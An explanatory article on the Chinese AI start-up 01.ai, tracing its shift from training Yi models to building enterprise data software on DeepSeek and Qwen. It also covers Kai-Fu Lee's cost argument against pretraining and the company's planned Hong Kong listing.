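# 01.ai's move from training AI models to enterprise software, and its planned Hong Kong listing

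## 01.ai from its founding in 2023 to the 2027 listing plan

The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.ai in Beijing in May 2023 to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company has since stopped building them. In an interview from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Bloomberg published on 20 July 2026, Lee said that 01.ai hopes to list in Hong Kong in 2027 and is raising money from private investors first. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that relayed the interview, reported that the company is also unwinding its offshore holding structure, in which a company registered abroad owns the Chinese business.

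The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, published the same day, described 01.ai's present business. The company adapts models released by other Chinese companies and adds software that brings together a client's scattered data so that executives can ask questions about it. Lee calls the product "Boss AI". On 21 July, Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reported that Lee attributed the change of business to the "DeepSeek moment", the shock after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap, capable models in December 2024 and January 2025. Both outlets put foreign clients at about half of 01.ai's business.

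01.ai had given up training models long before these reports appeared. Lee was arguing for affordable models over giant ones in the spring of 2024, and 01.ai parted with most of its training staff in January 2025. The listing plan was newer, but it had also surfaced some weeks before the reports, in a speech to employees that the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published on 28 May as *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026).

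| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Lee founds 01.ai in Beijing |
| Late 2023 | Investors value 01.ai at more than $1 billion; its model Yi-34B is in public use |
| May 2024 | 01.ai introduces the Yi-Large model and the consumer assistant Wanzhi |
| 16 October 2024 | Yi-Lightning enters the Chatbot Arena ranking in sixth place |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 2 January 2025 | 01.ai announces the transfer of most of its training staff to Alibaba |
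| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| March 2025 | 01.ai commits itself wholly to business and government clients |
| May 2026 | Huxiu reports Lee's 2027 listing target |
| 20 July 2026 | Bloomberg reports the listing plan and the private funding round |
| 3 September 2026 | 01.ai ends public access to its models |

### Lee, the founding and the first money

Lee was born in Taiwan. He worked at Apple, founded Microsoft Research Asia and later ran Google's business in Greater China, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*. He then spent more than a decade as a venture capitalist at his own firm, Sinovation Ventures, before 01.ai. The company's Chinese name, 零一万物, means roughly "zero, one, ten thousand things". Lee told his staff that he took it from the *Daodejing*, the Taoist classic, in which one gives rise to two, two to three, and three to everything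 else.

01.ai had many competitors from the start. Osawa and Yang of The Information described a contest in late 2023 among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups, which local media called "a war of 100 models". The Chinese government blocked OpenAI's services, which left the home market open to any domestic company that could build a good enough alternative. Lee called this phase the "qualifying round", in which companies still had to prove that they could build a strong model.

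A funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit valued 01.ai at more than $1 billion before the end of 2023. Bloomberg's *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Rai, 2024) credited the valuation to an open model that had beaten Silicon Valley rivals on several measures. By May 2024 Lee was about to close the second part of a $250 million round. Pandaily's *Kai-Fu Lee’s AI Startup, 01.AI, Completes Financing Round*, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported a round worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whose backers included an international strategic investor and Southeast Asian financial groups.

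Alibaba provided chips as well as money. Rai reported that 01.ai had stockpiled Nvidia processors when it became clear that the United States would ban exports of the best ones to China, and that Alibaba supplied additional H100s, the type developers were using at the time to train leading models. 01.ai made up the shortfall with slower H800s. It therefore relied on Alibaba, a much larger company, for part of its training hardware well before it transferred its training staff there.

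### Yi-34B, and what training a model involves

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, for example to make the model follow instructions or to suit it to one language or client. "Training from scratch" means doing the pretraining oneself, and a company that only fine-tunes has to get a pretrained model from somebody else.

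Pretraining 01.ai's first models was a far larger job than fine-tuning them. The company's technical report, *Yi* (2024), describes pretraining two models, with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters, on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. It says that pretraining a large model may take months on thousands of processors. For fine-tuning, the engineers used fewer than 10,000 sample dialogues, checking every one by hand, and 300 rounds of adjustment. They built on the published code for Llama, Meta's family of models, but produced the training data and weights themselves.

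01.ai then released Yi-34B as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable machines could download, run and fine-tune under its licence. The engineers had chosen its size, 34 billion parameters, with such users in mind. After compression, the model fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Yi-34B's results were good for the time but uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 76.3, against 69.1 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 83.0 for GPT-4. On C-Eval, a comparable exam in Chinese, it scored 81.4 to GPT-4's 69.9. It was weak at programming, averaging 32.1 to GPT-3.5's 54.8. The company compiled these figures itself, running some of the tests and copying other scores from public sources. A more independent check came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In December 2023,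 the chat version of Yi-34B had a rating of 1110 there, just under GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1117 and far below GPT-4 Turbo at 1243. A start-up about seven months old had roughly matched the family of models behind the original ChatGPT and released its model for free.

### Yi-Large and Wanzhi, May 2024

01.ai aimed its next large model, Yi-Large, at enterprise users. It sold access through an API and did not offer the model for download. An API lets a customer's software send text to a model on the supplier's machines, and the customer pays by the token. Rai gave the price as $2.50 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received, which Lee said was far less than OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo.

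Yi-Large's price was a stronger selling point than its performance. 01.ai later published scores for a preview version of the model beside those for the GPT-4o version dated 13 May 2024, the day Rai's article on Yi-Large appeared. The preview version scored 62.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 76.0 for GPT-4o. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 75.6, compared with 90.5 for GPT-4o. Lee told Rai that 01.ai would be "steps behind" when OpenAI's next model came, and compared the biggest models to a spaceship that is no use for getting from Sacramento to San Francisco.

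01.ai released Wanzhi, its first consumer application, alongside Yi-Large. Wanzhi was a free office assistant, similar to Microsoft's Copilot, that worked in Chinese and English. It made spreadsheets, documents and slides, took meeting minutes, interpreted financial reports and summarised whole books. People could use it in a browser on a PC or through the messaging service WeChat on a phone. Lee appeared in tutorial videos for it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He reasoned that Americans had had their "ChatGPT moment" seventeen months earlier, but no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to produce one in China.

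Wanzhi did not turn 01.ai into a consumer company. Two years later, Song (宋, 2026) asked Lee in *对话李开复* how the company had arrived at its present business. Lee said that the difficulty with consumer products was traffic, where the big technology groups were too strong. He had also been talking about profit since before Wanzhi's launch. In March 2024, Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that Lee expected a "reckoning" for AI companies that failed to make money. In May 2024 Lee described 01.ai as nearing profitability, but in his May 2026 speech, breaking even in some quarter of 2027 was still a goal.

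### Yi-Lightning, October 2024

01.ai achieved its best result as a model builder only weeks before it withdrew from model building. Its Yi-Lightning model entered the Chatbot Arena ranking on 16 October 2024 in sixth place, level with Grok-2 from Elon Musk's company xAI. Yi-Lightning's rating of 1287 was two points above that of the May version of GPT-4o, which had clearly outscored Yi-Large. It ranked second on questions in Chinese and third in mathematics.

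The company's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) credits the model's performance to work on its design, training methods, data and computing systems. The engineers call training on human feedback key to the Arena result. In this stage, people's ratings of sample answers steer the model, and Arena visitors judge answers in much the same way. The report also describes lower costs for training and running the model. Its mixture-of-experts design passes each token through only a few of its many smaller sub-networks, which reduces computing costs. The engineers also changed how the model keeps track of earlier text, which cut the memory it needs for long documents by up to 82.8%.

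The same report also compares Yi-Lightning with Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters that Alibaba had already published. Qwen2.5 scored higher on MATH (82.7 to 76.4), on HumanEval (86.0 to 83.5), and on a test of following precise instructions. Yi-Lightning was slightly ahead on graduate-level science questions and won all four comparisons judged by GPT-4o. 01.ai's engineers attributed this pattern to paying more attention to their own human assessments than to benchmark scores, and the Arena votes give that explanation some support. Even so, a business client in late 2024 could download a model about as good as 01.ai's best for free. 01.ai now adapts Qwen, among other models, for its own clients.

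### DeepSeek's releases and the end of training

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 2 January 2025, 01.ai announced that most of its pretraining and infrastructure staff would move to Alibaba. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

Lee probably decided on the transfer during 2024, earlier than in the short version of the story, in which he conceded after DeepSeek upset the economics of training. R1, which set off most of the shock, came eighteen days after the announcement. V3 came before it, but only by days or weeks, and a company seldom arranges to hand over most of its research staff that fast. DeepSeek's releases then probably made his decision look wise. Huxiu gives a similar account: outsiders first took the transfer for a defeat, and R1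 then put the remaining model start-ups under pressure that 01.ai had already avoided.

Lee has recalled that a third of the desks were empty at the worst point, and that almost nobody clapped when he presented the new strategy at a staff meeting. In March 2025, 01.ai declared itself "all in" on selling to organisations, according to the Huxiu (虎嗅网) article *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练，全面转向政企AI定制化服务* (2026). The company has since resumed hiring. The Next Web reported about 240 employees in July 2026, and 80 of the roughly 200 people who heard Lee's May speech were new.

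### Which companies are the AI Tigers

Press reports nearly always call 01.ai one of China's "AI Tigers", or "six little tigers", a name for the country's leading AI model start-ups. The usual six are Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.ai. *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), an essay published on Huxiu (虎嗅网), uses that list. The Next Web replaces Baichuan with DeepSeek, and Semafor and the Hong Kong Economic Journal also count DeepSeek as a Tiger.

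01.ai is the only Tiger to have left the race to build general models if the list includes DeepSeek, but one of two if it includes Baichuan, which turned to medical AI after DeepSeek's rise. The Huxiu essay treats 01.ai and Baichuan as the group's two embarrassments. The Standard's remark that all six Tigers have listed or are preparing to do so also depends on counting DeepSeek. Lee told his staff that once 01.ai breaks even, people should call it a leopard instead of a Tiger. This is a pun, because one Chinese word for leopard (金钱豹) contains the word for money.

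### The closed platform and the listing plan

On 10 August 2026, three weeks after the Bloomberg interview, 01.ai announced that it would close the public platform on which developers could try its models and rent them through an API. 凤凰网科技's *零一万物：大模型开放平台将逐步停止面向用户提供在线体验等相关服务* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that registrations and payments stopped that day, and that trials and API calls stopped at midnight on 3 September. Customers could claim refunds for unused credit until 3 December. The company cited a product upgrade and a closer focus on enterprise work. People who have copies of Yi-34B on their own machines can still use them, but Yi-Lightning, which 01.ai had launched through its developer platform, is no longer available unless the company offers it in some other way.

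In his May speech, Lee named 2027 as the target for the listing, and Song reported in June that 01.ai was preparing a new funding round. In the July interview, Lee added that the listing would come after the company's financial year ends in December, and that the private round would close at about the time 01.ai publishes its first annual results. He did not give the size of the round or name any investors. By the end of October, TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) had reported that state-backed investors in the city of Hangzhou had agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan.

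## Kai-Fu Lee's case against training models from scratch

Lee accepts that large models are useful and that somebody should train them. His argument is about which companies can do so and still make money. He has made it piecemeal, in interviews between January 2025 and July 2026, and the pieces fit together as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a competitive general model is a contest of resources, and only a few very rich companies can stay in it.
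2. When good models are free, a company earns little from owning one that is only about as good.
3. Adapting a free model costs a small fraction of what training a new one costs.
4. A start-up should therefore build on other companies' models and spend its money on products that clients will pay for.

Lee told Song in June 2026 that the industry would inevitably be concentrated in a few hands. He said a start-up had to ask how much money it would need to raise to come first, and how likely it was to succeed. In July he told Bloomberg, as The Next Web reported, that only companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" could still justify the cost. A training run costs the same whether a thousand people use the finished model or a hundred million, so the size of the audience matters. The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reported on an interview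 from March 2025 in which Lee said that only hundreds of millions of users could justify a pretrained model. He thought Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance could meet that test but "the rest of us" could not.

In Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), a translation of an interview with the Chinese business outlet LatePost, Lee estimated that the 5,000 to 10,000 processors needed for very large models cost $200 million to $300 million a year. 01.ai's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. The processors alone would have cost 14 to 21 times that, and Lee thought a start-up would fail with investors if its losses were even five times its revenue.

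Lee told LatePost that a company should stop being attached to pretraining once its own pretraining no longer produces better models than the open-source ones. In March 2025 he said that OpenAI's worst problem was a competitor that charged nothing, and that it mattered little whose model was 1% better.

In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, a 2026 interview, Lee advised most governments against training their own models. He recommended that they continue training a leading open model on their country's language, values and laws, which he said would cost a few million dollars instead of a few hundred million. In the Chinese version (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026), he distinguished this from simple fine-tuning and compared the open model to a semi-finished product that the buyer keeps working on. The same cost argument applies to start-ups. Lee told LatePost that nobody needs to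 rebuild Android to write a great mobile application, or Windows to write one for the PC.

DeepSeek's success supports Lee's premise about free models much better than his premise about resources. He told Bloomberg in March 2025 that DeepSeek needed only about 2% of the $7 billion that OpenAI had reportedly spent on operations in 2024. That is about $140 million, less than the annual processor bill that two months earlier he had thought too much for a start-up. DeepSeek had made competing cheaper, by his figures, but also less rewarding, because a start-up that spent $140 million on an equally good model would have to sell it against one that clients could download for nothing.

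Lee's advice to start-ups is also sound only while large companies keep paying for models and releasing them. If no company trained models, 01.ai would have nothing to adapt. When a Bloomberg presenter asked him in a November 2025 interview who pays for innovation when the models are free, Lee answered that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu subsidise it because AI is fundamental to their shopping, search and social media businesses.

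### The model that 01.ai dropped in 2024

In July 2026, Lee said 01.ai had changed its business because of the DeepSeek moment, which according to Semafor had changed the cost structure of training. He had given a different explanation in January 2025, before most of the events of that moment.

When Lee launched Yi-Large in May 2024, he announced that 01.ai had already started training its successor, Yi-X-Large, according to 扬帆出海, a Chinese site about companies expanding abroad. Yi-Large had hundreds of billions of parameters, and Yi-X-Large was to have a trillion or more. Lee told LatePost that he gave up the larger model between May and June 2024. Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap, and he had to choose between spending more on processors to build an even bigger model and building a company that made money.

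The company's finances supported the same conclusion. At the costs Lee estimated, the whole $250 million funding round he was then completing would have paid for about a year of processors. 01.ai concentrated on the mixture-of-experts design that became Yi-Lightning. Lee said the model ran several times faster than Yi-Large and was priced at a thirtieth of GPT-4o.

Lee is the only source for dating the decision to May or June 2024. He gave the interview to rebut rumours that his company was collapsing, so he had reason to present the withdrawal as long planned. But what he said and did that year is consistent with his account. In March he complained to Fortune's editor-in-chief, in the conversation Hetzner reported, that many model companies were run by researchers who cared only about making a great model. "That science fair phase needs to end," he said. The model 01.ai released in October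 was fast and cheap. If the date is right, Lee abandoned his largest model about half a year before DeepSeek released V3.

### Three reasons for leaving the largest models to others

Lee gave LatePost three reasons for the change of course: only large companies could keep developing the largest models, the returns to scale were slowing, and start-ups had to prove much sooner than in earlier technology booms that they could earn money.

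Developers had found that models improve fairly predictably as they add computing power and data, a pattern they call the scaling law. To illustrate diminishing returns, Lee said that going from one processor to ten might give the value of 9.5, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. Ten times the hardware would then give three times the result. He added that the supply of text on the internet was running out. LatePost objected that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 seemed to offer a second way to turn computing power into better performance. Lee thought that o1 strengthened the case for small, fast models, because users have to wait for each step of the reasoning.

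Lee was inconsistent about how far he doubted the scaling law. He told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in it to doubting it. In an interview the same week with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he said that the decision did not stem from doubt about scaling laws, although he also spoke of diminishing returns. He may have meant that bigger models still get better, but not by enough for a start-up to recover the cost. The slowdown in improvement cannot have been his reason for dropping Yi-X-Large, because he said that he saw it clearly in September and October 2024, about three months after he had given up that model.

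Lee had already been thinking about the pressure to earn revenue. He said that AI companies of the previous generation, such as SenseTime, had taken six to eight years to go from winning research competitions to having accounts fit for a stock market listing. Model start-ups, he said, would have to reach that point much sooner because they were spending faster. He wanted 01.ai to treat processors as an ordinary business expense, like computers or travel, with a known cost and an expected return.

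Lee still wanted to use a very large model as a "teacher", which labels examples and writes synthetic text to improve a smaller model when ordinary data has stopped helping. He believed that Anthropic was keeping its largest model, Opus, mainly to train the cheaper Sonnet that it sold. 01.ai could not afford to train its own teacher, so Lee looked for a large company that would train one.

### The Alibaba laboratory and the disputed layoffs

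That company was Alibaba, already a major investor in 01.ai. Alibaba's cloud division and 01.ai set up an Industry Large Model Joint Laboratory, which Alibaba leads. Under the plan Lee described to 36Kr, Alibaba would train the very large models, and 01.ai would use those to train small, inexpensive ones. Most of 01.ai's training staff moved to the laboratory and became Alibaba employees. So did most of its infrastructure staff, the engineers who keep training running across large numbers of processors.

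According to the 36Kr interview, both teams heard about the move in mid-December 2024. Later that month the pretraining staff received offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba division behind the Qwen models, and Alibaba Cloud took on the infrastructure staff. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, after the staff had learned they were leaving. Lee's talks with Alibaba had started earlier. He told LatePost that he had seen the need for this path by the third quarter of 2024 and discussed it with Alibaba after that.

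People in the industry were already talking about DeepSeek by November 2024, as the Bloomberg presenter recalled a year later. Lee was presumably watching it too, but he did not yet treat it as decisive. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 but before it released R1, LatePost asked him whether the company had a lasting advantage. He praised DeepSeek, said its strengths resembled 01.ai's own, and thought it was too early to call its lead exceptional.

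Accounts conflict over how the staff left. TechNode, citing 36Kr, reported that 01.ai had laid off its entire pretraining and infrastructure teams in mid-December, including a team in Silicon Valley. It was also rumoured that 01.ai was disbanding and selling the teams to Alibaba, which Lee called completely false on social media on 6 January 2025. He said staff who wanted to work on very large models had joined the laboratory, and that 01.ai still had small training and infrastructure teams.

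The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. In both versions, most of the people who trained 01.ai's models left its payroll and went to work for Alibaba. When 36Kr asked whether they had been free to stay, Lee declined to give details, so it is unclear how voluntary the move was. The evidence for a sale is weaker. TechNode wrote that Alibaba had offered people jobs, not that it had acquired the company, and Lee told LatePost that Alibaba had not bought 01.ai's assets. He would not say whether Alibaba had paid anything for the arrangement.

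Lee also denied having sold processors to Alibaba. He told 36Kr that 01.ai trained its models on rented cloud services and owned no processors it could sell. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's 2024 report that the company had stockpiled Nvidia chips. Either 01.ai had disposed of the chips in the meantime, or Bloomberg mistook rented machines for owned ones.

According to some rumours, 01.ai was short of money. Lee later told his staff, in the speech that Huxiu published, that during the worst period a friend had advised him to cut the company to ten people and live on its cash for more than a decade. This suggests that 01.ai was not about to go bankrupt, but the same cash might have paid for only a few weeks or months of training at the rates Lee quoted. The company had also lost its head of pretraining, Huang Wenhao, during 2024, at a time when, according to Lee, large companies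 were offering start-up staff enormous salaries. Lack of money and the loss of researchers probably influenced Lee as much as any theory about the industry. He did not hide this, since his main premise is that companies like his cannot pay.

### From smaller models to none, January to March 2025

In January 2025, 01.ai still planned to keep pretraining models. Lee told LatePost that these would be fast, cheap and of moderate size, and that the company was already working on a second version of Yi-Lightning. Gu Xuemei, one of his senior managers, remained responsible for training. Lee told 36Kr that no future model would be larger than Yi-Lightning, but he did not want tiny models either, because those with three or four billion parameters were too weak for many uses.

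Lee also said when he would stop training models from scratch. He thought no open model could yet replace Yi-Lightning for its combination of cost and performance, but if one ever did, 01.ai would make "pragmatic choices". That was a generous view of his own model. Alibaba's free Qwen2.5 was already about as good, so his condition was close to being met when he set it.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. In the March interview relayed by The Decoder, Lee said that Chinese chief executives were asking for DeepSeek's models before the end of January, and that it became "imperative" for 01.ai to make them its "primary bet". Zhang (2025) reported in *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption* that the company launched a platform on 17 March for installing and customising DeepSeek at client companies. The platform reused the name of Wanzhi, the company's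 consumer assistant from the year before. According to The Decoder, 01.ai had by then abandoned training its own models and relied entirely on DeepSeek's.

Pretraining at 01.ai therefore ended, at least as a strategy, between the second week of January and the middle of March 2025. Press reports often confuse this with the earlier withdrawal. TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (21 March 2025) is more exact, reporting that in January Lee gave up pretraining trillion-parameter models in favour of smaller, faster ones.

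The dates suggest that Lee stopped training models in two steps. He gave up the largest models in mid-2024, for reasons of cost and speed, and completed that withdrawal with the staff transfer. He gave up the smaller models about two months later, and DeepSeek is a good explanation for that second step. He had promised to keep training until open models replaced his own, and within weeks his clients were asking for an open model by name. Lee expected revenue of 100 million yuan in the first quarter of 2025, about as much as in the whole of 2024. The speed of the change suggests that he had not planned it. In early January he was counting on Alibaba's large models to improve his small ones, and by March he had staked the company on models from DeepSeek, an Alibaba competitor.

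By late January, however, most of the 01.ai staff who could have trained a rival to R1 already worked for Alibaba, which made it much easier to give up pretraining. 01.ai might have done so within the year even without DeepSeek, because Qwen was also free and improving. DeepSeek may mainly have affected when the company stopped and whose model it used first.

### How the argument changed after DeepSeek

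In March 2025, Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* reported that Lee expected three Chinese model makers to survive: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. That month he also told Reuters that it had become "courageous" for a start-up to invest in its own models, in a story The News published as *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months*.

Lee's comparisons also changed, giving the model a smaller share of the finished product. In January, he said the large companies would supply the equivalent of Windows or Android, and 01.ai would write the applications. In the Bloomberg interview on 20 March, according to 01.ai, he compared DeepSeek to just the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. 01.ai, which had stopped making models, would supply the rest of Windows, from the user interface to the applications.

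By November 2025 Lee no longer favoured one model. He told Bloomberg that 01.ai would use whichever was best, was "agnostic" between DeepSeek and Qwen, and, like the chipmaker Nvidia, did not care who won. He also put his argument about money more sharply, saying that no start-up was likely to raise even a tenth of what OpenAI could, which made training difficult however good its researchers were. He said he admired the courage of the smaller companies that still competed. His claim about fundraising was tested within months, when Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to investors in Hong Kong listings.

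In March 2026 Lee argued that even China's largest companies faced a limit on spending. He told the Financial Times that Alibaba could not lose $10 billion in a quarter, whereas OpenAI could. In his view, American developers were betting that the first company to reach human-level AI would crush all the others, while Chinese developers behaved more like a study group, publishing their models and learning from one another's. He compared the Chinese developers to the second country to attempt a moon landing, which has the advantage of knowing it can be done. He expected them to trail the Americans by about six months on average, and he thought most people in China expected the lead to keep changing hands.

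If the lead does keep changing, the case for adapting other companies' models gets stronger, because a company that adapts models can switch to a better one, while a company that trains its own risks owning one that has been overtaken. But the study group weakens Lee's claim about resources. Its members stay within months of the leaders on what he calls modest resources, so staying close to the front costs much less than being first. When he asked in June 2026 what it would cost to come first, he assumed that no lower place was worth having, which his rivals dispute.

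Lee's critics in the Chinese business press see the argument as an excuse for retreat. The sceptical Huxiu essay of July 2026 points out that he used to describe 01.ai's combined mastery of models, infrastructure and applications as its moat, then handed most of the first two to Alibaba before the applications had succeeded. Another Huxiu article, from June, says he talks of a new "AI 2.0" era to justify the choice ahead of a stock market listing. The criticism about the moat has some merit, because in March 2025 Lee was still saying that only companies with language-model expertise could make models run fast, although 01.ai had just parted with most of its infrastructure engineers. Still, the essays question his motives and consistency more than his premises, and a company can have good reasons to retreat.

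Lee was late to credit DeepSeek for the change, doing so in July 2026. In the June interview with Song, he had called it a business judgement about money and odds, and did not name DeepSeek as the cause. The short reports of the Bloomberg interview may have compressed a longer answer, since the words they quote directly are about balance sheets. The July explanation also suits a company seeking investors, because it presents a start-up's shortage of money as a shock that hit the whole industry. It is accurate for the smaller models that 01.ai stopped training in early 2025, but Lee had dropped the largest one the summer before.

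## What 01.ai sells: open-weight models joined to company data

When 01.ai staked its business on DeepSeek's models in March 2025, anyone could already download them for free, and Lee had to explain what clients would be paying for. According to 01.ai's account of his Bloomberg interview that month, he said companies struggled to get useful work out of DeepSeek because they lacked the software to connect it to their own records and build applications on it. He expanded on this to Song in June 2026, saying that many people liked DeepSeek on their phones, but companies that installed it often found that nobody used it. He compared the model to a very clever new graduate who does not know who reports to whom, which figures matter or who makes which decisions.

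01.ai now sells the missing software on two platforms. Wanzhi, which dates from March 2025, is mainly a set of tools for engineers. Wance AI, launched on 7 July 2026, is for executives, and Boss AI runs on it. The platforms' English names are WorldWise and TrueNorth.

### From Wanzhi to Wance AI

The first enterprise version of Wanzhi combined software and hardware. Lee said it cost less than the main competing products (Lv, 2025, *China’s 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek*). Zhang reported that 01.ai was aiming this version mainly at small and medium-sized companies, as a standard product it could deliver quickly.

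01.ai then rebuilt the platform around AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose a step, carries it out with other software, checks the result and continues until the task is finished. Version 2.0 of Wanzhi had agents that could plan a task, and version 2.5 let several agents work together, according to 01.ai's *Company Overview*. HKTDC's *WorldWise Enterprise LLM Platform*, an exhibitor listing from Hong Kong's trade promotion body, describes a product for installing models, fine-tuning them and developing applications.

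With Wance AI, 01.ai turned to a different kind of client. At the launch, Lee said the company's products were mainly for large enterprises and did not suit small ones, as Zhidongxi's *零一万物掏出4款企业AI产品，订单暴增5倍，李开复：我们和Palantir不一样* (2026) reported. He also said clients could not use them out of the box because 01.ai has to send engineers to set them up. 01.ai still uses Wanzhi in this work. On its product page *Investment*, it describes building a client's system with both platforms, using Wanzhi to develop and manage agents and Wance AI to support decisions.

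Wance AI has four parts. 01.ai compares the language model to a brain, the ontology (a structured description of the client's business) to a map, and "dynamic context" (up-to-date information about what is happening in that business) to satellite navigation (Li, 2026, *李开复携“一号位AI”进场，企业关系型Agent帮老板改善财报*). The fourth part, an operating system, assigns tasks and carries out actions.

### Building the system step by step

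01.ai's product pages explain what these parts are for but give few technical details, such as how the software stores the ontology. But engineers usually build such systems in much the same order, and the company's descriptions fit that order.

The first step is choosing a base model. The Next Web reported that 01.ai uses DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. The choice can depend on a model's licence, how well it handles the client's language, and how much hardware the client is willing to buy. A company that downloads a model also keeps a fixed copy, whereas the supplier of an online chatbot can change or withdraw its model at any time.

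The engineers may then fine-tune the model on examples of the client's work, which a general chatbot has not been trained on. Fine-tuning suits things that stay the same from one question to the next, such as specialist vocabulary, the layout of a report or the way to classify a complaint. It can also make a small model as good as a much larger one at a narrow task, which saves on hardware.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to give a model facts. A stock level can change within the hour, and a model fine-tuned on last month's figures may go on repeating them. The model also cannot reliably cite the source of a figure. If it was fine-tuned on the payroll, it could reveal a confidential salary to anyone who asks.

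Engineers normally use retrieval to supply a model with facts. When someone asks a question, the software searches the company's records and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. The records can be current, the answer can cite them, and the software can leave out whatever the user is not allowed to see. Some questions need a database query rather than a document search. To find out how many orders were late, for example, the software has to count every late order, which it can't do from a search that returns only the ten most relevant documents.

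Retrieval also fits Lee's wish to stay neutral between model makers. A client that moves from DeepSeek to Qwen can keep its data connections and ontology but must repeat any fine-tuning, because changes to one model's weights do not carry over to another. Much of what 01.ai advertises in Boss AI, such as warnings drawn from recent meetings, depends on retrieval. Fine-tuning probably matters more for the company's industry models and its work on national-language models for governments.

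Next the engineers connect the client's records, hardly any of which are in a public chatbot's training data. A large company typically keeps its customer records in one system and its orders, stock and accounts in another, with much else in email, meeting notes and spreadsheets. 01.ai's launch announcement, which the Chinese business site Caijing carried, lists chat messages, customer service requests and code changes among the sources for Boss AI. For factories, 01.ai also connects the systems that manage production, control machines and run the warehouse, according to its page *Manufacturing*.

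The ontology adds links that connected records may lack. One table may list orders and another the running hours of machines, without showing which machine makes the part an order is waiting for. On its page *Make AI Work*, 01.ai describes modelling "people, assets, processes, events, and decision logic" as objects that a computer can work with. An order, for example, becomes an object with a due date and links to a customer, a product, a factory and the manager responsible.

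Li reports that 01.ai regards the ontology as its main protection against competitors, which makes sense because its base models are available to everyone. The ontology is also hard to build. Lee told Song that much of the necessary knowledge, such as who really decides what, had existed only in people's heads, in meetings and in Excel files, so the engineers presumably have to get it by talking to staff.

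A system that can read all of a company's data needs to limit what each user can see. 01.ai says on its *Boss AI* page that the product works within the client's permission, security and audit limits, and on its *Investor AI* page that sensitive documents can have different levels of access. The safe way to enforce such limits is to remove records the user isn't allowed to see before they reach the model. Instructing the model not to reveal them is much weaker, because a clever user may find a prompt that gets around the instruction.

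Agents can then query the records and act on what they find. In the factory version, they call conventional programs for scheduling, failure prediction and statistical quality control, which are far more reliable at calculation than a language model working alone. Agents can also send reminders and follow up on decisions. On *TopSales AI*, 01.ai writes that important reminders and recommendations "support human confirmation", which leaves open whether a client has to confirm them.

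01.ai installs the software on the client's machines because, as The Next Web reported, companies increasingly insist on keeping sensitive data in-house. Open-weight models make this possible, but the client needs powerful hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take 671 gigabytes, about 28 times the memory of the consumer graphics card that could hold a compressed Yi-34B. 01.ai also offers an appliance for training and running models. The company says it has the top certification from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

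### Boss AI, TopSales AI and Investor AI

01.ai launched three applications with Wance AI. All of them use the same method on different records.

| Product | Intended user | Records it combines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss AI (老板AI) | Chief executive | Meetings, email, reports, messages, finance and project data | Daily priorities, warnings, and a list of commitments still open |
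| TopSales AI (销冠AI) | Head of sales | Customer records, calls, quotes, contracts, delivery and payment data | A judgement of each possible deal and the next step for each department |
| Investor AI (投资官AI) | Investment officer | Business plans, accounts, interviews, due diligence reports | Checks for contradictions, lists of risks, papers for the investment committee |

Boss AI grew out of Kaifu AI, an assistant that Lee used inside 01.ai. He told Song that it could read meetings, pick out key employees, warn that someone might leave and help to think through strategy. The commercial product similarly summarises meetings that the chief executive did not attend, including points of dispute, and looks for "people risks" in important teams. It is meant to raise problems without being asked. The reason, according to the launch announcement, is that trouble with a client or a delivery shows up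 in meetings and messages well before it reaches the accounts, so an executive who relies on monthly figures learns of it late.

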